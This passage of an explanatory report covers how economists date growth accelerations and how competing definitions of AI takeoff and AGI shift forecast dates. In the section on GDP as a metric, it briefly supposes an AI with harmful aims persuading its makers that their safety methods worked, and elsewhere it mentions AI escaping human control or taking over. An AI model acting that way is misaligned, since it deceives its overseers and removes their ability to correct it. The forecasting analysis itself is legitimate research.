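In most provinces the index of marital fertility, I_g, stayed on a plateau for some years and then fell by at least 50%. Coale dated the onset to the point at which it had fallen by 10%, because marital fertility never recovered after falling that far. The threshold therefore also serves as a persistence rule. If such falls always last, researchers needn't wait twenty years to confirm each one. However, the evidence comes only from European provinces where the decline went to completion, and a country elsewhere might behave differently.

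The threshold is relative to each province's own plateau, and the plateaus ranged from about 0.5 to nearly 1. A province at 0.9 could therefore count as having started its decline while another at 0.5 did not. This fits Coale's view that the plateaus differed because of breastfeeding and the separation of spouses, whereas the decline came from deliberate birth control.

But a 10% fall comes some time after birth control begins. If couples who practise it have 40% fewer children, a quarter of all couples must be practising it before the index falls by 10%. In *What Do We Know About the Timing of Fertility Transitions in Europe?*, Guinnane, Okun and Trussell showed that such indices may fail to detect the beginning of a decline. If the delay varies from province to province, two provinces that reach the 10% fall on the same date may have begun birth control at different times.

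By the 10% rule, fertility began to decline between 1890 and 1920 in 53% of Europe's provinces, some of them industrial and others rural. Members of the project inferred from these dates that economic change could not be the main cause and that the idea of birth control must have spread through shared attitudes and networks. The dates seem to be weak evidence for this, because the window is thirty years long and almost half of the provinces fall outside it.

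Brown and Guinnane object to the size of the areas and to the statistics used to explain the decline, not to the 10% cut-off. The average Prussian province in the project's German study had more than 900,000 people. A later study by Galloway, Hammel and Lee divided Prussia into 407 districts with about a twelfth as many people on average, and Brown and Guinnane used 138 rural districts in Bavaria, where the project had used eight provinces. Both studies found that economic and social conditions clearly influenced fertility. Averages over large areas conceal much of the variation that would reveal this influence. They can also obscure the dates, since a province's fertility falls by 10% if a third of its people cut theirs by 30% and the rest change nothing.

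Brown and Guinnane also object that Coale's theory concerned change over time, whereas much of the project's analysis compared provinces at a single date. Such comparisons mix the fertility decline with the old differences in breastfeeding that Coale had said were irrelevant to it. They note that they have shown these problems only for Germany.

### How long the evidence takes

All of these rules work better in retrospect. Hausmann and colleagues' filter needs seven years of data after the starting year, so in their 2004 paper they could not identify any acceleration that began after 1992. The *detection lag* is the time between a change and the point at which the data can show it. Part of this lag comes from the rule and part from the data.

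Suppose an economy has always grown by 2% a year, with random variation of 1.5 percentage points from year to year, and its trend then rises by 1 point to 3%. An average over n years has a standard error of 1.5/√n. By the usual convention, an increase is convincing once it reaches two standard errors. For an acceleration of size Δ and yearly noise σ, this takes

n = (2σ/Δ)²

years. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 1, n is 9. Because the formula squares the ratio, an acceleration of half a point takes 36 years, whereas one of 2 points takes just over two. One of 10 points shows in the first year, when it is already more than six standard errors above the old average.

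Nine years is optimistic for two reasons. First, luck is as likely to lower the measured average as to raise it, so a real acceleration of 1 point has only an even chance of passing the test after nine years. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 18 years. Second, the calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old growth rate exactly. If that rate is estimated from 20 years of data, the wait for two standard errors rises from nine years to about 16. If there are only nine years of earlier data, no amount of later data will be enough, because later data can't reduce the uncertainty about the old rate.

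American productivity in the 1990s is a similar case. Output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, and from about the end of 1995 it grew roughly one percentage point faster. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, argued as early as 1996 that productivity was rising faster than the official figures showed. Most professional forecasters did not raise their long-run projections by much until 1999 or 2000, four or five years after the change. Even then, economists such as Robert Gordon doubted that the improvement extended far beyond computer manufacturing.

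Data revisions account for some of this delay. The first published figures for those years gave little sign of an acceleration. Later revisions raised them, so today's figures for 1996 show an acceleration that economists could not have seen in the figures available that year. In one such revision, in October 1999, American statisticians began to count business software as investment, which added to measured output.

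Four or five years is still quicker than nine. Waiting the full nine years would have confirmed the acceleration in about 2004, roughly when it ended. Economists could also look at company profits, low inflation and investment in computers, which made a lasting change more plausible than the productivity series alone did.

Recessions take less time to recognise because output falls sharply. In the United States a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when they began and ended. It waits until it is confident that later data will not change its mind:

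| Turning point | Date | Announcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of recession | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 months |
| Start of recession | March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months |
| Start of recession | December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
| End of recession | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |
| Start of recession | February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months |
| End of recession | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 months |

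The committee announced the start of the 2001 recession in the month the recession ended, and the start of the 2020 recession two months after it ended. The committee normally expects a recession to last more than a few months, but it made an exception in 2020 because the fall in output was so deep and widespread. It is sensible to require less persistence when a change is larger. Under an eight-year rule, an acceleration of 10 points takes as long to confirm as one of 2, although the larger one is beyond reasonable doubt much sooner.

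### Early alarms and false ones

Factories have long monitored their machines with a rule that detects large changes sooner than small ones. In the economy described above, the analyst would subtract the old 2% trend and another half point from each year's growth, then add the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The rule signals an acceleration when the total passes a set limit. An acceleration of 10 points adds about 9.5 to the total in its first year, whereas one of 1 point adds only about 0.5 a year and takes much longer to reach the limit.

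The choice of limit determines both how late the alarm comes and how often it is false. If the yearly noise is independent and follows a bell curve, the approximate averages are:

| Limit on the running total | Wait to detect a 1-point acceleration | Time between false alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5 to 6 years | 23 years |
| 6 points | 11 years | 120 years |
| 9 points | 17 years | 510 years |

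If a rule gives one false alarm every 120 years in a single series, an analyst who applies it to 110 countries, the number Hausmann and colleagues studied, would get almost one a year. A search over many countries, technologies or benchmarks therefore needs a higher limit than the study of one series, and so takes longer to detect a take-off.

Better noise reduction or a second source of evidence can improve both columns at once. Knowing the causes of accelerations would help most, because a government could then watch for them. Hausmann and colleagues found that a change of political regime raised the probability of an acceleration by about 5 percentage points, and an exceptional improvement in export prices relative to import prices raised it by about 4 points. But most accelerations had no link to the usual causes, and most economic reforms did not lead to an acceleration.

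The best limit depends on whether a false alarm or a late detection does more harm. Greenspan was slow to raise interest rates in the late 1990s partly because he judged early that productivity growth had picked up, and he turned out to be right about the trend. When productivity growth slowed around 1973, American officials went on assuming something close to the old trend for years. They overestimated how much the economy could produce, and some economists blame part of that decade's inflation on the error.

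## Where do definitions of AI takeoff place its start and its end?

Economists can run a break test or a growth filter on any output series, but testing for an AI takeoff requires first choosing what would count as one. Some writers start the takeoff when an AI matches people across most cognitive work, others when it can do a fifth of that work, and others when it can do all of one company's programming. Some end it with superintelligence, others with a year in which world output doubles. Forecasters who expect much the same events can therefore report very different takeoffs. Tom Davidson, for example, has given takeoff lengths of both three and ten years for the same technology.

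### From human level to superintelligence

In the classic definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a takeoff begins when an AI reaches roughly human level and ends when it is far more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. Bostrom measures this interval in clock time. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists his three speeds: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

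Both ends of Bostrom's interval are hard to locate. AI surpasses people at some tasks long before others, so there may be no single moment when it reaches human level. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls AGI and superintelligence slippery terms. She says that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder version of it. A milder definition gives AGI an earlier date but doesn't change the date of superintelligence, so the takeoff between them looks longer. If one forecaster dates AGI to 2027 and another to 2030 only because they define it differently, the lengths of their takeoffs differ by three years even if they agree about every event.

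Cotra finds it more illuminating to measure the takeoff by physical technology. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past twenty years, these fields then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or even days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the factories that make its chips and machines, so progress speeds up over several years and outsiders can see it coming. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly at most, which would mean no takeoff. This measure has the advantage that people outside AI companies could observe it, but somebody would have to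 judge how many years of ordinary progress a new battery represents.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about where a takeoff would happen. Yudkowsky expected a *foom*, or hard takeoff, in which a single AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control, perhaps by improving itself. Hanson expected progress to spread across many projects, with none far ahead of the others. He argued that machine intelligence could make world output double within months, though people often classify his view as slow takeoff. Yudkowsky was describing a change in a single system, while Hanson was describing a change in the whole economy. If Yudkowsky is right, the takeoff could end before statisticians publish that quarter's economic figures.

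### Doubling world output

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise the takeoff is fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought a slow takeoff more likely because he expected somebody to work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody built AGI itself, and he expected that the worse version would already transform the economy. He guessed that years, rather than months or decades, would separate AI that brings 50% growth from AI that brings 100%.

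Doubling in four years takes average growth of 18.9% a year, since 2^(1/4) is 1.189. The test asks whether the economy spends four years at that pace, about six times its usual growth, before a year of 100%. It classifies the shape of an acceleration but does not date its start, which needs an onset criterion such as the first year of 10% growth. Consider two paths on which output starts at 100:

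| Year | Growth on path A | Output on path A | Growth on path B | Output on path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 10% | 119 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 20% | 143 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 35% | 193 | 10% | 124 |
| 6 | 60% | 308 | 40% | 173 |
| 7 | 100% | 617 | 100% | 347 |

Output first doubles within a year in year 7 on both paths. On path A, it more than doubles from year 3 to year 6, growing by a factor of 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.35 × 1.60 = 2.85, so the takeoff is slow. On path B, it grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.10 × 1.40 = 1.63 over the same years, which is less than a doubling, so the takeoff is fast. Growth first reaches 10% in year 3 on path A and in year 5 on path B. If the takeoff starts then and ends in the year of 100% growth, it lasts four years on path A and two on path B.

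The word "complete" matters in this test because nearly every path would pass if the four years could overlap with the year of doubling. On path B, for example, output triples in the four years that end one month before the end of year 7. Christiano also predicted an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. Path A fails this second test, so it counts as fast here even though it is slow on the main test. Its first two-year doubling, counted in whole years, comes in years 5 and 6. If growth had been 3% a year before year 1, output would have risen by only 61% in the eight years before that doubling.

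The test cannot be applied if output never doubles within a year. Steady growth of 25% a year would be an enormous change, but output would take about three years to double, so there would be no one-year doubling to compare with. The test also fits Yudkowsky's forecast badly. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so nobody would record a year of extreme growth.

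The probability of a fast takeoff also depends on the definition. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, pointed out that a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires AI to become capable of doubling world output in four years, firms to use it widely enough to do so, and superintelligence not to arrive for at least that long. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts for the AI Futures Project, put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% on an intuitive definition and at about 85% on Christiano's.

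*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains how technology can improve gradually and still fail the test. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI's part grows ever faster, but it starts so small that it hardly affects the total until it is about to overtake the rest.

A reply in the comments works out when this happens, assuming that AI is a perfect substitute for human work and that human output stays at 100. If AI output triples every year until it also reaches 100, total output over the last four years goes from 101 to 104, 111, 133 and 200, and the next year it doubles to 400. The four-year rise before that is 98%, and a little growth in human output would take it past 100%. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would start from a total of 150, and output would have risen by only about 50% in the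 four years before. The post's scenario therefore needs AI output to grow by more than about three times a year, which is fast but not absurd. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the growth of frontier AI companies' revenue at about 4.1 times a year, although revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI produces and such growth may well slow.

Tobias Baumann, another writer on AI risk, would measure takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI's share of world economic activity rises, which avoids having to say when AI reaches human level. In the tripling economy, the ratio of AI output to human output triples every year, so AI's share follows a logistic curve. The turnover time, in which AI goes from a 10% share to a 90% share, is exactly four years, because the ratio has to rise 81-fold, or 3⁴. In such an economy, Christiano's test amounts to checking whether the turnover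 time is longer or shorter than about four years.

Baumann also allows measuring time by how fast the economy grows or society changes, instead of by the clock. His indicator would be hard to measure. If competition made AI's services almost free, their share of spending could shrink even while AI did most of the work.

### Tasks that AI could do

Tom Davidson studied takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in a report called *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. His takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends when it could do 100% of them as well as a human professional. He also gave probabilities for the same interval in AI research alone. All of them assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and he warned that they were not robust:

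| Takeoff lasts less than | Tasks in the world economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Measuring takeoff by the tasks AI can do in AI research, instead of in the whole economy, changes its median length from three years to between three and ten. Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than most work. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might already be doing 40% of those in AI research and speeding that research up by a factor of about 1.8. Takeoff in AI research therefore starts earlier, when AI speeds up research less, so early progress is slower.

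The length of a takeoff depends on how far apart its two thresholds are and how fast AI gets from one to the other. Davidson measures both in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess is that training AI to do all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them. He expects effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year in this period, and possibly a hundredfold. The takeoff would last 5.7 years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate. His median estimate of three years corresponds to growth of about 22-fold a year.

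These thresholds concern what AI could do, whether or not anybody uses it. Davidson calls this the capabilities takeoff and distinguishes it from the impact takeoff, which depends on use. If people keep control of AI, he expects it to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but he expects firms to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. Firms are slow to reorganise, as American factory owners were with electric motors, and workers and governments may resist. He thinks the impact takeoff could be faster than the capabilities takeoff if AI escaped human control.

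Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* restates Davidson's takeoff interval as the time from AI that can do 20% of all human jobs to AI that can do 100%. Counting jobs is different from counting tasks, because an AI could do a fifth of the tasks in every job without being able to do any whole job. A takeoff measured in jobs could start years later and so be much shorter.

### The ladder from automated coder to superintelligence

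The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI and instead forecasts a series of milestones. Several of them involve *research taste*, skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

| Milestone | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, using 5% of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can also match the research taste of the company's best researcher, using 1% of its computing power |
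| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

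The project defines "twice as far" in standard deviations. If the best researcher is s standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is 2s above the best, or 3s above the median. The best of a thousand people is typically about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the milestone would be 9.3 above it, or about 7 for a company with a hundred researchers. Nobody has seen ability at that level, so an observer would probably have to judge the end of the takeoff by what the AI achieves.

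The definition of the automated coder has become simpler. In 2025 it was an AI that, if dropped into the present, would be as productive alone as a company's human coders without any AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Both versions compare AI alone with people alone. A company could therefore pass the milestone without laying anyone off, because it might get the best results from using both together.

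In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project also linked the milestone to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo sets the threshold at 20 times, while the full model implies 32. He estimates that uplift minus one doubles every five months. At that pace, going from 20 to 32 would take three and a half months, so the choice of threshold hardly changes the milestone's date.

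The choice of starting milestone matters more. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland forecast the time from the automated coder to superintelligence. Their previous forecast, *AI 2027*, started from a superhuman coder, which had to match the company's best programmer, work 30 times faster and run in 30 times as many copies. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses "takeoff" only for the period after the superhuman AI researcher and treats the earlier period as part of the forecast of when such AI will arrive. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, "AI takeoff" means a single event, the full automation of AI research.

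With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years, with a median of about five years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. His median was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

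Much of this uncertainty is about whether AI would keep improving faster and faster without extra computing power, which writers call a *software intelligence explosion*. In a 2025 study for Forethought, a research group, Davidson and Houlden start from the point where AI has taken over AI research and ask how quickly and how far software alone could then improve. According to the AI Futures Project, the study's main evidence is the decline over time in the computing power AI needs to reach the same performance. The AI Futures Project looks instead at how quickly AI's research taste improves, and also allows for growth in computing power.

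The condition for an explosion is easy to derive. Suppose that each doubling of AI's research productivity needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, because good ideas get harder to find. The AIs doing the work have meanwhile become twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is greater than 1, b is less than 1 and progress speeds up. *AI 2027* had b at about 0.7. In the median case of the new model, b is 1.2 if research taste alone improves, although doublings speed up in 38% of its simulations. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 1.6 years with b at 0.7 and 13 years with b at 1.2. In the full model, growing computing power shortens the slower case.

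The later 2026 update lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. The AI Futures Project also clarified that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so its takeoff lengths leave out any delay a government might impose.

To see how far the definitions diverge, imagine one future in which AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in year 0. The automated coder arrives in year 1, the superhuman AI researcher in year 2, human-level AI in year 3 and superintelligence in year 4. AI then spreads through the economy as in the tripling example, with human output growing by 3% a year, and world output first doubles within a year in year 9. The definitions give these takeoffs:

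| Definition | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: share of tasks AI could do, 20% to 100% | Year 0 | Year 3 | 3 years |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder to superintelligence | Year 1 | Year 4 | 3 years |
| METR: superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year |
| World output: first year of 10% growth to first of 100% | Year 6 | Year 9 | 3 years |
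| Baumann: AI's share of output, with thresholds of 10% and 90% | Year 7 | Year 11 | 4 years |

### Can output date an AI takeoff?

In that imagined future, superintelligence exists two years before world output grows by 10%. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that something like this is quite likely and that it makes gross domestic product (GDP) a poor guide. He cares most about the date of the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

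More capable AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth. Each requires certain AI abilities and follows them after some delay. The two dates will coincide only if the abilities and the delays are similar, and Kokotajlo sees no reason to assume that they are.

Kokotajlo expects the point of no return to come before faster economic growth, by which he means something like 9% a year for the whole world. Growth that fast would require new factories, new products and AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. But a single AI that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to guide a political faction to power. An AI with harmful aims might only need to convince its makers that their safety methods had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it never showed up in economic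 output. Kokotajlo does not regard these scenarios as conclusive, and he accepts that faster growth could come first.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but on his reading of the figures world output did not really speed up until about 1850. One respondent objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought and that output in the most advanced countries is a better indicator than world output.

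Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates of English productivity support the critic, since they put the start of growth at about 1600. But the population figures in the same reply show that Spain's growth rate barely changed, from 0.11% to 0.13% a year, and Spain had conquered Mexico and Peru well before 1600. The precedent therefore still holds in a weaker form, in that the country that made many of the early conquests was not the one whose growth took off.

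Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected output to accelerate first. Christiano thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products, so firms could deploy them and speed up growth in the months or years before much better versions exist. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the same post, supported the opposite view with evidence that general purpose technologies can slow growth at first. The two sides disagree about whether one generation of AI will spread through the economy before a much stronger one replaces it. Electricity and computers spread slowly, which suggests that AI could too, but neither technology helped to design its own successors as quickly as AI might.

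Davidson gave a chance of about 15% that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when AI able to disempower humanity first exists. This gives Christiano's view only limited support, because $3 trillion is about 3% of world output. Spread over three years, it would raise growth by one percentage point a year, far short of Kokotajlo's 9%. Like the one-point acceleration considered earlier, such a rise could take nine years or more to confirm. Economic effects could therefore come before such AI, as Davidson expects, and still be too small to serve as a warning.

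Output also understates some kinds of progress. Suppose AI makes the goods that account for half the cost of a fixed basket ten times cheaper and leaves the other prices unchanged. The cost of the basket falls from 100 to 55, so a given income buys 1.8 times as much. If those goods became 10,000 times cheaper, the same income would buy only twice as much. Because the unchanged half makes up most of the remaining cost in both cases, a thousandfold difference in what AI can do has little effect on the total.

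Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: smaller AI failures to learn from, many different kinds of AI, wide concern about the risks, several leading projects instead of one or two, and a world that new technology had already made strange. He gives two scenarios in which this definition and Christiano's disagree. In one, weaker AI has alarmed everybody for years, but products take so long to spread that growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. This is slow by his definition and fast by Christiano's. In the other, a government takes over the country's computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is fast by Kokotajlo's definition and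 slow by Christiano's.

His definition is closer to what a government would want to know, but he admits that it has no precise criteria. It therefore can't settle disagreements about the date, and the point of no return might become clear only long afterwards, if ever. World output is much easier to check and remains a reasonable indicator of when AI has transformed the economy, but it is a poor guide to how long there is to act.

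### Why "slow takeoff" came to mislead

Christiano once described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years, such a takeoff would take 1.5 to 15 years. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so he would call much of Christiano's range moderate. A reader who knows only the word "slow" could think that society has a lifetime to adjust.

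*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* describes a second confusion, between how long a takeoff lasts and how soon it comes. Its author had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. Christiano also happened to expect advanced AI later than many others did, which made the mistake easier. But a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner, because AI helps to develop better AI throughout instead of only near the end. Of the two growth paths compared above, the slow one reaches 10% growth two years before the fast one, and its output is 78% higher by the end of year 6.

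Yudkowsky rejected graphs in which the slow-takeoff curve stays above the fast-takeoff curve until both reach superintelligence at the same time. He thought the date of superintelligence also depends on who is right about how AI improves, and that the slow curve should reach its high point later. The two growth paths above avoid this dispute only because both are assumed to have their first one-year doubling in year 7.

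A takeoff can also be smooth and short. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer for the future he models, in which progress is gradual and continuous but also fast. Astral Codex Ten compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

A comment on the post about the term gives a numerical example. Suppose that training transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetical operations and training superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Both amounts are so large that reaching them could take decades, but the second is only about three times the first, so superintelligence might follow transformative AI by a year. Such a takeoff would be late, smooth and short, so it would be "slow" only in the sense of being smooth.

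The post's author proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or with "soft" and "hard". Others suggested "long" and "short", or a contrast between takeoffs concentrated in one company or country and those spread over many. These terms describe different properties, so none of them could replace "slow" and "fast" in every use. Another commenter objected to any pair of labels, because one person may call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than six months, while another requires more than ten years. He prefers to name a start and an end and then estimate the time between them. One interval he cares about runs from when senior officials take AGI seriously to when a group of AIs could take over the world if they wanted to. He concedes that both ends are vague and depend partly on who is in government, but he chose them because governments could take unprecedented action during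 that interval.

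## How far do forecast dates for advanced AI depend on the definition?

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted in October 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. AI Impacts randomly assigned some researchers to a question about tasks and others to one about occupations. The two groups should therefore have held much the same beliefs on average, so nearly all of the 69-year gap between their answers must come from the wording.

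Most comparisons of AI forecasts don't isolate the effect of the definition. A forecasting website, a panel of economists and an AI company may each have a different event in mind, and they may also disagree about how fast AI is improving. If their dates are twenty years apart, the definition could explain all of the gap or none of it. To separate the two causes, researchers have to vary either the question or the group answering it, and keep the other as similar as possible.

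### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts defines *high-level machine intelligence* as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people adopt. *Full automation of labour* means that for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts received 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence and 774 about full automation.

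Researchers answered the latest edition in December 2024, but it came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian business news site, gives its medians, which continue the earlier trend:

| Answers from | Every task | Every occupation | Gap | Wait for occupations as a multiple of wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
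| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap in forecast dates almost halved between 2022 and 2024. But the researchers shortened both expected waits in roughly the same proportion, so they still expect full automation to take about four times as long as high-level machine intelligence, and their forecasts are no more consistent than before.

The newest medians are also older than their publication date suggests, because the researchers made their forecasts before any of the 2025 and 2026 AI systems existed. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal that AI Impacts uses to find researchers.

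### Why the dates lie decades apart

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and it could come earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet the researchers' median forecasts put full automation decades later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but a group that had thought the matter through could hardly give both forecasts.

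AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the definition as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This makes the long gap between high-level machine intelligence and full automation look more reasonable than it is, because matching a typical person in most jobs is far easier than beating everyone in all of them.

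According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but they think the definitions and phrasing may contribute. "Every task" may make AI researchers think of the short, well-specified problems on which they test their systems, while "every occupation" may make them think of the hardest job they can imagine and everything it involves. Respondents asked about jobs may also find it hard to ignore adoption.

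In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked another group to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, and to estimate how likely machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would then be. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Suppose that high-level machine intelligence has an even chance of arriving by 2047, the survey's median, and that the wait for it and the further wait for vastly better machines each have a constant chance of ending each year. The vastly better machines then have an even chance of existing by about 2080, which is 36 years before the forecast date for machines that are merely better at every occupation. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different people, but no plausible refinement would close a gap of that size. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called it "a very large survey full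 of contradictions".

Some of the 69 years comes from expressing opinions as median dates. If an event has the same chance of happening every year and a median wait of m years, the chance that it happens within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

The chance reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. On this assumption, it reaches 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations. The two forecasts are therefore ten years apart at a 10% threshold and 69 years apart at 50%.

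Small changes of opinion can also move a distant median by decades. A researcher might well put the chance of full automation within forty years at 30% one day and 20% another. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the first estimate implies a median wait of 78 years and the second 124 years.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asked for answers in two forms. For each question, half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the event would happen within set periods, which for high-level machine intelligence were 10, 20 and 40 years. People may answer the two forms inconsistently, even though both should express the same belief. A researcher might name 2045 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%, yet give a 30% chance when asked about 2043.

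To combine the two kinds of answer, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. The published median is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. In the version that asks for probabilities, respondents don't give a median year, and the last year they were asked about was 2063. If AI Impacts used the same periods for occupations, half of the evidence for 2116 comes from curves extended more than fifty years beyond 2063.

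The forecast date also depends on how the researchers' answers are averaged. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some event by 2050 at 95%, 45% and 40%. The mean is 60% and the median is 45%, so a curve of means would pass 50% before 2050 but a curve of medians would not. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses medians, and also merges the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate. It found that other writers had reported the task dates far more widely than the occupation dates, and argued that having no single headline result left room for selective interpretation. Merging the answers prevents anyone from quoting only the earlier date, but it gives a date for an event that no question described and hides how much the wording matters. It therefore seems better to print separate medians for tasks and occupations.

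### Published dates and the events they refer to

The other well-known dates come from people who chose their own questions as well as their answers. Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a Turing test, a test of ambiguous pronouns and the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and must learn an old video game in under 100 hours of play. The stronger definition requires a system to talk with judges for two hours without being identified as a machine, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

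The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, along with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey round from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

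The AI Futures Project forecasts the steps from an automated coder to superintelligence. The blogger thezvi quotes its forecast of November 2026 in *Quickly, There's No Time*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) extends recent trends to the point where AI can carry out months-long research projects. OpenAI has set a target date for an automated AI researcher. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, in *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, describes AI that does AI research as a firm goal of the leading companies.

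| Source | Event | Date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
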